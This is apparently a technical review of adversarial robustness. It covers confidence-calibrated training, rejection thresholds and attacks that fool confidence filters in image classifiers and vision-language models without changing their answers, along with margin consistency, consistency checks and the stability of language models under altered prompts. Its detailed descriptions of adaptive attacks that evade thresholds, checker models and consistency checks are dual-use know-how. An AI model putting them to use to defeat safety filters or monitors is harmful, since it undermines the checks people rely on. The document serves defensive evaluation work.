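RErr(τ) = Σₙ max 1[f(xₙ + δ) ≠ yₙ and c(xₙ + δ) ≥ τ] / Σₙ max 1[c(xₙ + δ) ≥ τ],

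where each maximum is over all changes δ within the budget, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The denominator counts the test images that have at least one version within the budget that passes the threshold. The numerator counts those that have a version that both passes and gets a wrong answer. If 190 of 200 images have a version that passes, and 95 of those have one that passes with a wrong answer, the error is 95/190, or 50%. The unmodified image is one of the versions, so mistakes on unmodified images also count if they pass the threshold. With a threshold of zero, every version passes and the formula gives the usual robust error.

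The standard model's error under attack was 100% even with the threshold, because on every test image Stutz and colleagues found a wrong answer with high enough confidence to pass. Usual attacks try to lower the probability of the correct class, which can leave the probability split between several classes. Their attack instead used PGD to raise the probability of whichever wrong class could reach the highest value.

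### Training confidence to fall with distance

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to give the correct answer with high confidence everywhere within the budget, but sets no target beyond it. Stutz and colleagues argued that this high confidence is hard to extend sensibly beyond the budget, so the model can make confident mistakes just outside it. Their alternative, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), teaches the model to be less confident the further an image is from the original.

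Each training batch is half clean images and half attacked ones. For the attacked half, the procedure searches for the change δ that gives a wrong class the highest probability. It then trains the model towards a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all K classes:

target for the correct class = λ + (1 − λ)/K, and for every other class (1 − λ)/K,

where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.

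Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, so the target falls steeply. With ten classes, the target for the correct class is 100% on the original image, 41% at a tenth of the budget, 15% at a quarter and 10% at the full budget, where all classes are equal. If the model continues this pattern beyond the budget, a threshold can also reject inputs with larger changes or changes measured in other norms.

This can also remove a conflict between accuracy and robustness. In an example by Stutz and colleagues, the data consist of two points exactly ε apart with different labels. Adversarial training requires both labels at the same place, so at best the classifier gets the rarer point wrong. If that point makes up 30% of the data, the error is 30%. CCAT trains for equal probabilities at distance ε, and the best classifier under its training objective gets both points right.

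The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. All columns except the first give the error with the threshold applied, and the last covers corruptions such as noise and blur. The only manipulations used to train CCAT and the adversarially trained model were L-infinity changes of up to 0.03, slightly less than 8/255.

| Training | Clean, no threshold | Clean | L-infinity 0.03 | L-infinity 0.06 | L2 2 | L1 24 | Corruptions |
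|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.3% | 7.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12.3% |
| Adversarial, half of each batch | 16.6% | 15.5% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 16.2% |
| CCAT | 10.1% | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 58.8% | 8.5% |
| TRADES, larger network | 15.2% | 13.2% | 43.5% | 81.0% | 70.9% | 96.9% | 15.0% |

Against the attack used in training, CCAT had an error of 68.4%, slightly worse than adversarial training's 62.7%. Against the L2 attack, which neither model was trained on, CCAT's error was 52.2%, far better than adversarial training's 98.4%. The L2 budget of 2 is larger than the L2 length of any change used in training, which is at most 1.66 for a CIFAR-10 image. But CCAT did little to stop L-infinity changes of twice the training budget, where its error was 92.4%.

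CCAT also kept most of the standard model's clean accuracy, and its confidence scores were more useful for identifying ordinary mistakes. By the same calculation as before, the threshold rejected more than a third of its wrong answers on clean images. CCAT also rejected every one of the meaningless images in a test that started from random noise and searched nearby for images that would receive high confidence. The standard model accepted 83% of the images in that test.

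### Attacks that a single search misses

The hardest part of testing a threshold is finding the most confident wrong answer. Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks on SVHN, a dataset of street-number images, and counted each restart from a new point as a separate attack, for a total of 84. They kept the most confident wrong answer found for each image.

| Training | Error under the best single attack | Error under all attacks combined |
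|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, half of each batch | 52.1% | 56.0% |
| CCAT | 23.6% | 39.1% |

Using only the best single attack would have understated CCAT's error by 15.5 points and the adversarially trained model's by 3.9. The next-best single attack on CCAT produced an error of only 13.7%. One likely reason is that CCAT makes confidence almost flat near the edge of the budget, so the gradient provides little guidance for an attack's search.

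Goodfellow (2018) notes in *New CleverHans Feature* that if the threshold is at least 50%, an attacker who targets a single image doesn't need to know the exact value, because the best attack is the one that makes the model most confident in a wrong answer.

Testing CCAT against 84 attacks was not enough to establish its robustness. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) tested it with stronger attacks and compared it with other defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They set each defence to reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images. An image counted as a success only if the model accepted and correctly classified the clean version, and either rejected or correctly classified every altered version.

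| Defence | Success at 8/255 | Success at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| TRADES with a consistency check | 57.1% | 21.9% |

CCAT now came last at both budgets. Chen and colleagues attribute its low score to their attacks being stronger than the original ones. Their thresholds and definition of success also differ from those of Stutz and colleagues, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. They tested only L-infinity attacks, so it's unknown how well CCAT's advantage in L2 would hold up.

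The consistency check in the last row is their own method. It runs a short PGD attack on each incoming image, with a budget of about 1.4/255, and rejects the image if the model's answer changes. A manipulated image often lies just past the decision boundary, so another small change can reverse the answer. The check takes ten gradient steps per image, which is far more computation than reading off the confidence.

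### The cost of rejecting and the limit on what it can add

Most tests treat the rejection of an altered image as a success, but rejection can cause problems. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to intervene. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean MNIST images, but Chen and colleagues found that changing each pixel by at most 0.02 could make it reject 99.3% of them. An attacker could use such changes to interrupt a service, even if the model never accepts a wrong answer.

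Rejection also can't make a hard robustness problem much easier. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any model that is robust with rejection at a budget of ε can be turned into an ordinary classifier, one that never rejects, that is equally robust at ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original model on the incoming image, and if it accepts, return its answer.
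2. If it rejects, search within ε/2 of the incoming image for any image that it accepts, and return the answer for that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most ε/2. There is always an image for the search in step 2 to find, because the clean image is within ε/2 of the incoming one and the model accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of the incoming image, and so within ε of the clean one. The original model gives no wrong answers in that range, so the answer must be right.

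The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does, so a claim about rejection should be as surprising as the claim about classification it implies. For example, 90% robustness with rejection at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best comparable CIFAR-10 model had about 79%. The results claimed for 12 of 14 published detection methods implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Other researchers later broke many of these methods completely.

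### Whether robust models know when they are wrong

Adversarial training can change a model's confidence even when that isn't the goal. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust models from RobustBench with standard models of the same designs. The robust models consistently had lower average confidence in their wrong answers, even on clean images. Under PGD attacks, the standard models were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

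On clean CIFAR-10 images, the reported mean calibration error is 0.19 for the robust models and 0.67 for the standard ones. The second figure can't be an ordinary average gap between confidence and accuracy, because a model that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5 points on average. The definition used includes a setting that gives more weight to the largest gaps, which may explain the figure. The results on overconfidence don't depend on this figure.

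Lowering a model's confidence helps a threshold only if confidence falls more for wrong answers than for right ones. Four of the CIFAR-10 models, two robust and two standard, had unusually low confidence in all their predictions, and this didn't make them better calibrated. For the robust models as a group, confidence was a useful sign of mistakes on clean images and under PGD, which resembles the attacks used in their training. Under attacks they hadn't seen, it was about as weak a sign as in standard models.

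*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) tested how well six established adversarial training methods work when the model can reject inputs. It scored each method by AUGRC, which reflects how many wrong answers get through across all possible thresholds, so lower is better. Higher robust accuracy didn't reliably bring a better score. One method, IKL-AT, averaged 69.9% accuracy over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, against 68.1% for plain adversarial training, but its AUGRC was slightly worse (8.00 against 7.85).

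Such reversals seem to be exceptions. When methods with basic data augmentation were compared under AutoAttack, the more accurate one also had the better AUGRC in 13 of the 15 possible pairs, partly because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer that the threshold could let through.

With a confidence threshold set to keep the error among accepted answers at 5% under AutoAttack, three of the strongest methods could accept only 18% to 26% of the images. Choosing that threshold also requires attacked images, and a threshold chosen using only clean images might let through more mistakes.

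Sournac and colleagues proposed training a model to keep both its answer and its confidence stable under attack. The model outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and it is trained on input changes chosen to distort this evidence as much as possible. Average accuracy rose to 71.8%, from 70.3% for the best earlier method, and AUGRC fell from 7.7 to 6.5. The tests used AutoAttack and PGD, which try to cause wrong answers regardless of the model's confidence, so an attack aimed at confidence might do more damage.

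### Attacks that change the confidence and leave the answer alone

An attacker can also defeat a threshold without causing any new mistakes. In the example of the ten photographs, suppose the threshold is 90%, and small changes to the photographs raise the model's confidence in its two wrong answers above it and lower its confidence in three of the right ones below it. The system now accepts three right answers and two wrong ones. Its error rate among accepted answers rises from 0% to 40%, although the model's accuracy is still 80%.

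Galil and El-Yaniv built an attack that makes a model's confidence misleading without changing its answers. It moves the input one step along the gradient, lowering the model's confidence if its answer is right and raising it if the answer is wrong. If the step would change the answer, the attack halves the step and tries again. The attacker has to know which answers are right, or have another model that can guess accurately.

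An attack on the confidence scores of EfficientNet-B0, an ImageNet model with 77.7% clean accuracy, changed each colour value by at most 1.3/255 and by about half that on average. Averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of answers accepted), the error among accepted answers rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. Almost all of the 20% of answers with the highest confidence were wrong. The attack changed none of the model's answers, so monitoring its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

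SelectiveNet, a model built to reject inputs, did no better. It has a separate output, trained together with the classifier, that determines which answers to accept. One version had 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an error of 0.67% on the 78% of images that it accepted. Under attack, with the model still accepting 78% of images, that error rose to 8.29%. It would be 8.3% if the model accepted all of its mistakes, so the attack caused it to accept nearly all of them.

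Galil and El-Yaniv also tested an EfficientNet-B0 trained partly on adversarial examples and concluded that this training gave no significant protection. At the budget of 1.3/255, its average error was 57.0%, no better than the standard version's. At a tenth of that budget, its error was 14.5%, compared with 29.2% for the standard version, so the training did help against very small changes. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that adversarial training focuses on changes large enough to change the model's answer, while an attack on confidence can use smaller ones.

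#### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked the confidence of four of these models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. They changed only the image, by at most 8/255, and required the model to give the same answer, character for character.

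The study tested seven measures of confidence. Some use the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, while others use small classifiers, called probes, trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. Each model was tested on 500 questions from each question set that it had answered correctly and 500 that it had answered incorrectly. Across the 12 combinations of model and question set, the median AUROC of the seven measures was between 0.72 and 0.83 on clean images. Under attack, it was at most 0.09, which means that wrong answers almost always received higher confidence than right ones.

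That result assumes an attacker who knows which answers are right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried an attacker who doesn't know this and instead treats the model's confident answers as right and its unconfident ones as wrong. For the two measures on which they could test this fairly, the median AUROC fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. This attack is much weaker, but confidence still tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

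They then tested a complete filter whose threshold let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. In the worst case, the attack made the filter accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2% on the half-right, half-wrong question set. After they adjusted for how often each model is normally wrong, an attack aimed directly at the filter made it perform worse, in all 12 combinations, than accepting every answer.

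The damage depended on fitting the change to the particular image and model:

- **The same model.** Attacks on word probabilities lowered their AUROC by 0.44 to 0.76.
- **Another model.** The same altered images lowered the AUROC of other models by at most 0.05. Only two of the four models served as the source of these images.
- **One fixed change for every image.** This did about as much damage as random noise of the same size, with a difference of at most 0.024.
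- **Random noise.** In the one combination with detailed figures, noise lowered the AUROC of seven measures by at most 0.08 and slightly raised it for two of them.

Keeping a model's parameters secret may protect its confidence scores from manipulation, but not for every kind of model. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked image classifiers using ten substitute networks and needed only the target's answers. With a perturbation budget of 1.3/255, the attack raised EfficientNet-B0's average error among accepted answers from 6.9% to 18.5%, and a larger budget raised it to 30.1%.

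A second vision-language model that checks the answers is also safe only while the attacker can't access it. In nine pairings that Khanmohammadi and colleagues could test fully, the checker's average AUROC was 0.69 on clean images and 0.59 on images altered to fool the first model. It fell to 0.50 when the attacker could query the checker's scores, and to 0.22 when the attacker had access to its gradients.

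Other defences failed or had serious drawbacks. In one test, averaging confidence over many noisy copies of an image gave an AUROC of 0.78 under an attack that ignored the averaging, but an adaptive attack designed to account for it reduced the AUROC to 0.20. Probes trained to resist the attack became less informative on clean images. On one combination, the most resistant probe reached an AUROC of only 0.39 under attack, while its clean AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.63.

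The one partial exception came when the models produced longer answers that all differed from one another. The probes on two of the four models then kept an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.62 under attack. Khanmohammadi and colleagues couldn't explain why these two models resisted the attack and the other two didn't.

### What to measure before relying on a threshold

A threshold set on clean images is useful against ordinary mistakes, and often against corruptions and random noise. It can also stop attackers who look for any wrong answer without considering confidence, or who have no access to the model and no good substitute for it. Its record on clean images says nothing about an attacker who can search for confident mistakes, so a developer who expects one needs further measurements, all with the threshold fixed beforehand on clean images:

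- the error among accepted answers when several attacks, each with many restarts, try to raise confidence in a wrong answer, and the tester keeps the worst result for each image;
- the coverage on clean images, and the share of images that an attacker can get rejected with a very small change;
- the error among accepted answers when an attack moves only the confidence and leaves every answer the same;
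- the accuracy of the system under attack with the threshold and without it.

Comparing a model's accuracy on all attacked images with its accuracy on those that pass the threshold can show that the threshold does harm. If the model is right on 80% of all attacked images but on only 60% of those that pass, the people who receive its answers would be better off without the threshold.

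## Whether confidence shows which decisions are easy to reverse

Most adversarially trained image models are least confident in the decisions that are easiest to reverse, at least on ordinary inputs. But a model can be more than 99.9% confident in an answer that a small change to the input reverses. In a standard model, almost every decision is easy to reverse, however confident the model is.

### Four combinations of confidence and distance

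How far an input must move before the model's answer changes depends on the logit margin and on how fast that margin can shrink as the input changes. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proves that the answer can't change within a distance equal to the margin divided by the fastest rate at which it can shrink nearby. The CLEVER score estimates this distance. Confidence reflects the margin but not the rate, so two equally confident decisions can take very different amounts of input change to reverse.

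The table shows four decisions by a two-class model, assuming that the margin shrinks at a constant rate.

| Decision | Confidence | Logit margin | Fall in margin per 1/255 of change | Change that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and stable | 99.8% | 6 | 0.3 | 20/255 |
| Confident and brittle | 99.8% | 6 | 6 | 1/255 |
| Unconfident and stable | 62% | 0.5 | 0.025 | 20/255 |
| Unconfident and brittle | 62% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/255 |

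A classifier of cats and dogs made some confident decisions that were hard to reverse and others that were easy to reverse. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, left black cats out of its training photographs. The "cat" answer that was hardest to reverse, relative to the classifier's confidence, was for a picture of a light-coloured cat. The classifier also confidently labelled dogs with light fur, or on a light background, as cats, but unusually small changes to the pictures reversed those answers.

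A decision can be stable even when the model's confidence in it is low. Dividing all of a model's logits by 10 lowers its confidence but doesn't change any decision or any input's distance from the decision boundary. For the cat photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 1, confidence drops from 84% to 39%. Stopping training early can have a similar effect. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, trained the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network for only 50 steps. Its accuracy was 79.3% and its average confidence only 25.5%, yet it kept its answer in 90.9% of trials with mild changes such as a slight blur.

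When the classifier that averages 10,000 weak features gets an average only 0.001 on the right side of zero, its decision has low confidence and is easy to reverse. A calibrated version would be 65% confident, and shifting every feature by just over 0.001 would reverse its answer.

A confidence threshold sends unconfident decisions to a person, whether or not they are brittle. This limits the harm, though the model decides fewer cases. But the threshold accepts decisions that are confident and brittle. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal these either, because it counts them as ordinary successes or ordinary mistakes. A brittle decision can be right or wrong, since the input can lie just on either side of a decision boundary.

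### Flip points and adversarial distance

An input's distance from the point where the model's decision changes can also reveal mistakes that confidence does not. In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) defined a flip point as an input for which two classes tie for the highest score, and they computed the closest flip point to each input. Their networks gave many wrong answers with very high confidence, but misclassified inputs tended to be much closer to a flip point than correctly classified ones. For misclassified inputs, the class on the other side of the closest flip point also tended to be the correct one.

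Bennette and colleagues used an attack that needs only the model's answers to find a small change to each image that reversed the model's decision. They measured the average change per pixel and subtracted the average change needed for images of similar confidence. The result, the adversarial distance, is negative when a decision is easier to reverse than the model's confidence suggests. People then checked the images with the lowest values.

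If a model is 95% confident in each of 20 answers, one of them should be wrong on average. Of the cat and dog images, the first 20 the search selected contained about four times as many mistakes as the model's confidence implied, and the first 50 contained more than twice as many. The other search methods found mistakes at almost exactly the expected rate. Checking the answers the model was least confident in revealed more mistakes in total, but the model's low confidence was already a reason to doubt those answers.

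These tests somewhat favoured the method, because Bennette and colleagues built a weakness into each classifier or its test images. Besides leaving out black cats, they trained a face classifier on colour images and tested it on grey ones, and they trained a shoe classifier for too long. The results show that distance can provide information beyond confidence when a model has learned a misleading cue, but they don't show how often that happens in practice.

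### Margin consistency

Finding the minimum perturbation for one image can take thousands of passes through a network, whereas the logit margin is available as soon as the network answers. Ngnawé and colleagues worked out when the logit margin can replace the search. They define the input margin, d_in, as the size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. For right answers, it is the same as the minimum perturbation. A model is margin-consistent if the input margin and the logit margin, d_out, rank all inputs in the same order:

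d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) if and only if d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂), for every pair of inputs.

Ngnawé and colleagues proved that a model has this property if and only if, for every perturbation budget, some threshold on the logit margin perfectly separates the brittle inputs from the rest.

A test image is brittle if a change of at most 8/255 can reverse the model's decision, and stable otherwise. The property is sufficient because the logit margin of the brittle image with the largest input margin can serve as the threshold. Every other brittle image has an input margin no larger than this one's, so its logit margin is no larger either. Every stable image has a larger input margin and therefore a larger logit margin.

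To see why it is necessary, suppose the two margins rank two images in opposite orders. Image A has an input margin of 10/255 and a logit margin of 1, while image B has an input margin of 4/255 and a logit margin of 3. At a budget of 8/255, only B is brittle, but any logit-margin threshold high enough to flag B also flags A, whose logit margin is lower.

The logit margin is closely related to confidence, but the two aren't interchangeable when there are more than two classes. With ten classes, a logit margin of 2 can give a confidence from 45%, if the other nine classes have equal logits, to almost 88%, if one of them has nearly all the remaining probability.

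#### Why the two margins might agree

A network's last layer is linear, so the boundary between two classes is flat in the feature space computed by the earlier layers. An input's distance to that boundary in feature space is (z_i − z_j)/‖w_i − w_j‖, where z_i and z_j are the logits for the two classes and w_i and w_j are their weights. If ‖w_i − w_j‖ is about the same for every pair of classes, the logit margin z_i − z_j is roughly proportional to this distance.

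Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the earlier layers also preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in directions that lead to the boundary. They found that distances between inputs correlated with distances between the corresponding features, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Limiting how fast a network's scores can change ensures that an input near the boundary has a small logit margin, but this isn't enough for margin consistency because an input far from the boundary can have a small one too.

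#### Tests on robust models

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 CIFAR-10 models and 13 CIFAR-100 models, all trained for robustness, on 10,000 images each. They estimated the L-infinity input margins with FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. The table gives results for six of the models at a budget of 8/255.

| Model and developers | Images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Rank correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
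|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4, Ding and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 84.4% | 41.4% | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83.4% |
| XCiT-M12, Debenedetti and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 57.3% | 0.71 | 0.943 | 32.8% |
| ResNet-18, Addepalli and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 80.2% | 51.1% | 0.82 | 0.979 | 13.3% |
| PreActResNet-18, Rice and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 53.8% | 19.0% | 0.83 | 0.966 | 18.1% |
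| PreActResNet-18, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | CIFAR-100 | 61.5% | 28.9% | 0.85 | 0.980 | 12.4% |

The rank correlation is Kendall's tau. A value of 0.28 means the two margins rank 64% of image pairs in the same order, and 0.85 means they do so for about 92%. The AUROC is the probability that a brittle image has a smaller logit margin than a stable one. The last column gives the share of stable images that a threshold wrongly flags when it is high enough to catch 95% of the brittle ones.

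The AUROC was above 0.94 for 29 of the 32 models and 0.93 for another. It was clearly lower for the other two, which are in the first two rows. If 500 of 1,000 images were brittle, a threshold that caught 475 of them would also flag about 66 of the 500 stable images for the ResNet-18 by Addepalli and colleagues, but about 413 for the WideResNet by Ding and colleagues.

The WideResNet by Ding and colleagues is also the model whose clean accuracy was misleading about its robustness. Both exceptions were trained with methods that directly increase the distance between inputs and the decision boundary. That may have weakened the link between distance and logits, although two models are too few to tell. Robust accuracy doesn't show whether the link holds. The model by Xu and colleagues is one of the most robust in the study, while the one by Rice and colleagues is the least robust and has a rank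 correlation of 0.83.

For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict a substitute for the input margin from the model's internal features. They trained it on 5,000 training images whose input margins they had estimated by attack. The AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.885 for the model by Ding and colleagues and from 0.833 to 0.937 for the one by Xu and colleagues. The false alarm rate fell to 51% for the Ding model, which is still high, and to 33% for the Xu model.

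#### What the ranking leaves out

Margin consistency concerns only how decisions rank, so it doesn't determine the confidence level at which a decision becomes stable. For a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, 95% of brittle images had a logit margin below 11.04. The other 5% had margins of at least 11.04, which with ten classes means a confidence above 99.98%. For a WideResNet by Pang and colleagues, 95% of brittle images had a margin below 1.69, which means a confidence of at most 84%. Rejecting answers below 90% confidence would therefore remove at least 95% of the WideResNet's brittle decisions but accept some of the ResNet-18's.

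The averaging classifier's logit margin is exactly proportional to its input margin, so it is perfectly margin-consistent. On a typical input, a calibrated version would be about 99.999998% confident, yet shifting each feature by just over 0.03 would reverse its decision.

The evidence for margin consistency also comes from clean test images. Ngnawé and colleagues found that nearly all of FAB's adversarial examples had very small logit margins, so the threshold would flag them. But FAB searches for the smallest change that works, so its examples lie just across the boundary. An attacker who goes on to raise the model's confidence in the wrong answer can also increase the logit margin.

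The method is of little use for standard models at the usual perturbation budgets, because nearly all their decisions are easy to reverse at 8/255 and there are almost no stable ones to identify.

### Checking whether an answer survives mild changes

A test that needs less computation than an attack is to make a few harmless changes to an image and see whether the model keeps its answer. Kalita and Singh used six: a rotation of 2 degrees, slight changes in brightness and contrast, weak noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages label stability, which is the share of changes that leave the answer the same, and 1 minus the average change in confidence. They tested how well this score separates right answers from wrong ones, which is a different task from finding brittle decisions.

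On clean images, the score was worse than confidence alone. The table gives the AUROC for three groups of models.

| Models | Confidence | Logit margin | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional networks with a new last layer | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Pretrained transformers with a new last layer | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

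The consistency score also needs seven passes through the network instead of one, which made it 8 to 15 times slower. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, label stability was about as good as guessing at identifying mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the logit margin.

Kalita and Singh explain the overlap with an inequality. If a change to the image moves the logits by a vector Δ and alters the answer, then

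logit margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

Suppose the logits are 4 for cat and 2 for dog. The smallest change that makes them tie lowers the cat logit by 1 and raises the dog logit by 1. This change has a length of √2, which is the margin of 2 divided by √2.

An answer therefore changes only if the margin is small or the logits move far. The model's output already contains the margin, so label stability can add information only if the logits move differently for right and wrong answers with the same margin. On clean images, the size of the movement barely separated right from wrong answers within groups of images with similar margins (AUROC 0.515).

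The inequality can also be used to predict stability from the margin alone. Kalita and Singh measured how far the six changes moved the logits of 1,000 unlabelled images, then set a margin threshold that these movements would rarely exceed, allowing a failure rate of 5%. Of the new images, 23% passed the threshold, and at most 0.3% in any run both passed and had the model's answer change. The model was right on 98.9% of the images that passed and 82.6% of the rest. However, the guarantee covers only these six changes on images like those used to set the threshold, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses a different change.

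#### When noise or an attack has inflated confidence

The consistency score did better than the logit margin when noise had made the model overconfident. Under four kinds of noise, confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points on average, and the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. A consistency score based on blurring alone worked best, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

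Across all 19 kinds of corruption, consistency was slightly worse than confidence. Kalita and Singh also trained a model to combine the two. Under noise, its AUROC was only 0.009 higher than that of confidence alone when it was trained on clean images, and 0.002 higher when it was trained on corruptions other than noise. The gain reached 0.067 when the training data included other kinds of noise. The consistency check is therefore most useful when a developer already knows what kind of disturbance to expect.

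They then attacked 14 standard CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and tried to tell the attacked images from clean ones. At a budget of 2/255, the AUROC was 0.83 for consistency and 0.37 for confidence. At 8/255, it was 0.73 for consistency and 0.02 for confidence, because the attack had made the networks more confident in their wrong answers than in most answers on clean images. Measuring how far the mild changes moved the networks' internal features worked even better, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94.

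These attacks did not account for the check. On four of the networks, Kalita and Singh also tried an attack designed to find wrong answers that would survive the six mild changes.

| Weight given to surviving the check | Answers changed at 4/255 | AUROC of the check | Answers changed at 8/255 | AUROC of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 86% | 0.67 |
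| 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

With the highest weight, the attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, but few of the attacks changed the answer. Kalita and Singh conclude that an attacker can rarely both fool the model and evade the check. But in the middle row, an attacker at 8/255 still changed 86% of answers and made the check much less reliable, so a stronger attack might both fool the model and evade the check.

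A stable answer can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to any attack. Kalita and Singh trained models on retinal scans, only 8% of which showed a condition called drusen. One network recognised drusen in only 12% of the test scans that showed it, and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as its other answers.

### Confident decisions that depend on little evidence

For records such as loan applications, the likely disturbance is a missing, outdated or unreliable field. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) defines a high-confidence brittle case for such records as one where the model's confidence is at least 0.90 and hiding or disturbing some of the fields either changes the predicted class or removes at least half of the margin.

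The second condition extends the definition to some decisions that lose support without being reversed. With two classes, for example, a confidence of 99% corresponds to a margin of about 4.6, and halving that margin lowers the confidence to 91% but leaves the answer unchanged.

To predict which cases are brittle, Cenacchi and colleagues put each record through three steps:

1. Replace each group of related fields with neutral values, one group at a time, and record how much the margin falls.
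2. Replace the groups together, starting with the one that caused the largest fall, and count how many it takes to change the answer.
3. Weaken the fields gradually and record how severe the damage must be before the answer changes.

The score gives equal weight to the average loss of margin, the number of groups and the severity. The tests covered seven datasets and eight established kinds of model, plus a variant introduced in the same paper, and used random masking, dropout and noise to decide which cases were actually brittle. The score's AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.434 for confidence and 0.510 for the best score based only on the model's original output. When reviewers could check only a fifth of the confident cases, choosing them by the score caught about 90% of the brittle ones, while choosing them by confidence caught 32%.

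The comparison probably overstates how well the score performs, because both the score and the test depend on weakening the same fields. In a more realistic test, based on fields that were missing or unavailable in the original data, the score's AUROC fell to 0.827, still well above the 0.481 for confidence. The AUROC for confidence is also hard to interpret, because a case must have high confidence to count as brittle. The review test avoids this problem by including only confident cases.

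### When measuring both is worthwhile

A developer can check whether a robustly trained model's logit margin is a good substitute for distance to the decision boundary by attacking a small sample of images. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 images per model to choose a logit-margin threshold, then estimated robust accuracy by counting how many of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and above the threshold. The estimate was good for the strongly margin-consistent models, but not for the two exceptions. If logit margin and distance rank the sampled images similarly, attacking the rest of the clean images would add little. Otherwise, the developer needs to measure the distances or use a learned substitute.

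The sample has to resemble the inputs the model will receive. If the margins agree closely on clean photographs, that doesn't show they will agree on noisy or manipulated ones, where the logits may be misleading. A second measurement can add information when the logits mislead, but a developer should test it against an attacker who knows about it.

Distance can't replace confidence as a sign that an answer is right, because some mistakes on retinal scans were stable. Using both is most helpful for confident decisions, where a short distance can identify answers that deserve review even though they would pass a confidence threshold.

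## Whether benchmark scores predict how language models handle altered prompts

A language model that answers nearly every benchmark question correctly usually keeps its answers when someone rewords the questions or mistypes a few words. Benchmark scores are less useful for judging which of two similarly accurate models is steadier, and published results don't show that the scores predict how well a model resists instructions planted by an attacker. Recent studies seem to contradict one another largely because they tested different kinds of change and measured robustness differently.

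### Measuring a change to a text

An image test can limit how much each pixel value changes, but text has no natural measure of change. Replacing "increase" with "decrease" changes two letters and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can replace most of the words without changing the correct answer. Researchers therefore specify the kind of change, such as paraphrases, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant added text, or instructions that conflict with the user's request.

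Some studies also measure how much a prompt was changed. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, calculated this as 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two versions. If both versions have 100 characters and 90 of them match, the size of the change is 1 − 180/200, or 10%.

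Even a small change to a prompt can change the right answer, so researchers check for this separately. Golsefid had a language model generate 5,673 altered versions of 100 school maths problems. Automatic checks tested whether the numbers were intact, and for most kinds of change a language model also judged whether the meaning was unchanged. Of the altered versions, 4,473 passed.

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used two language models to screen 4,200 sets, each containing a French question and two altered versions. Three human annotators then reviewed 26 sets with failed or invalid screening results and 210 others chosen at random, and the researchers replaced four sets.

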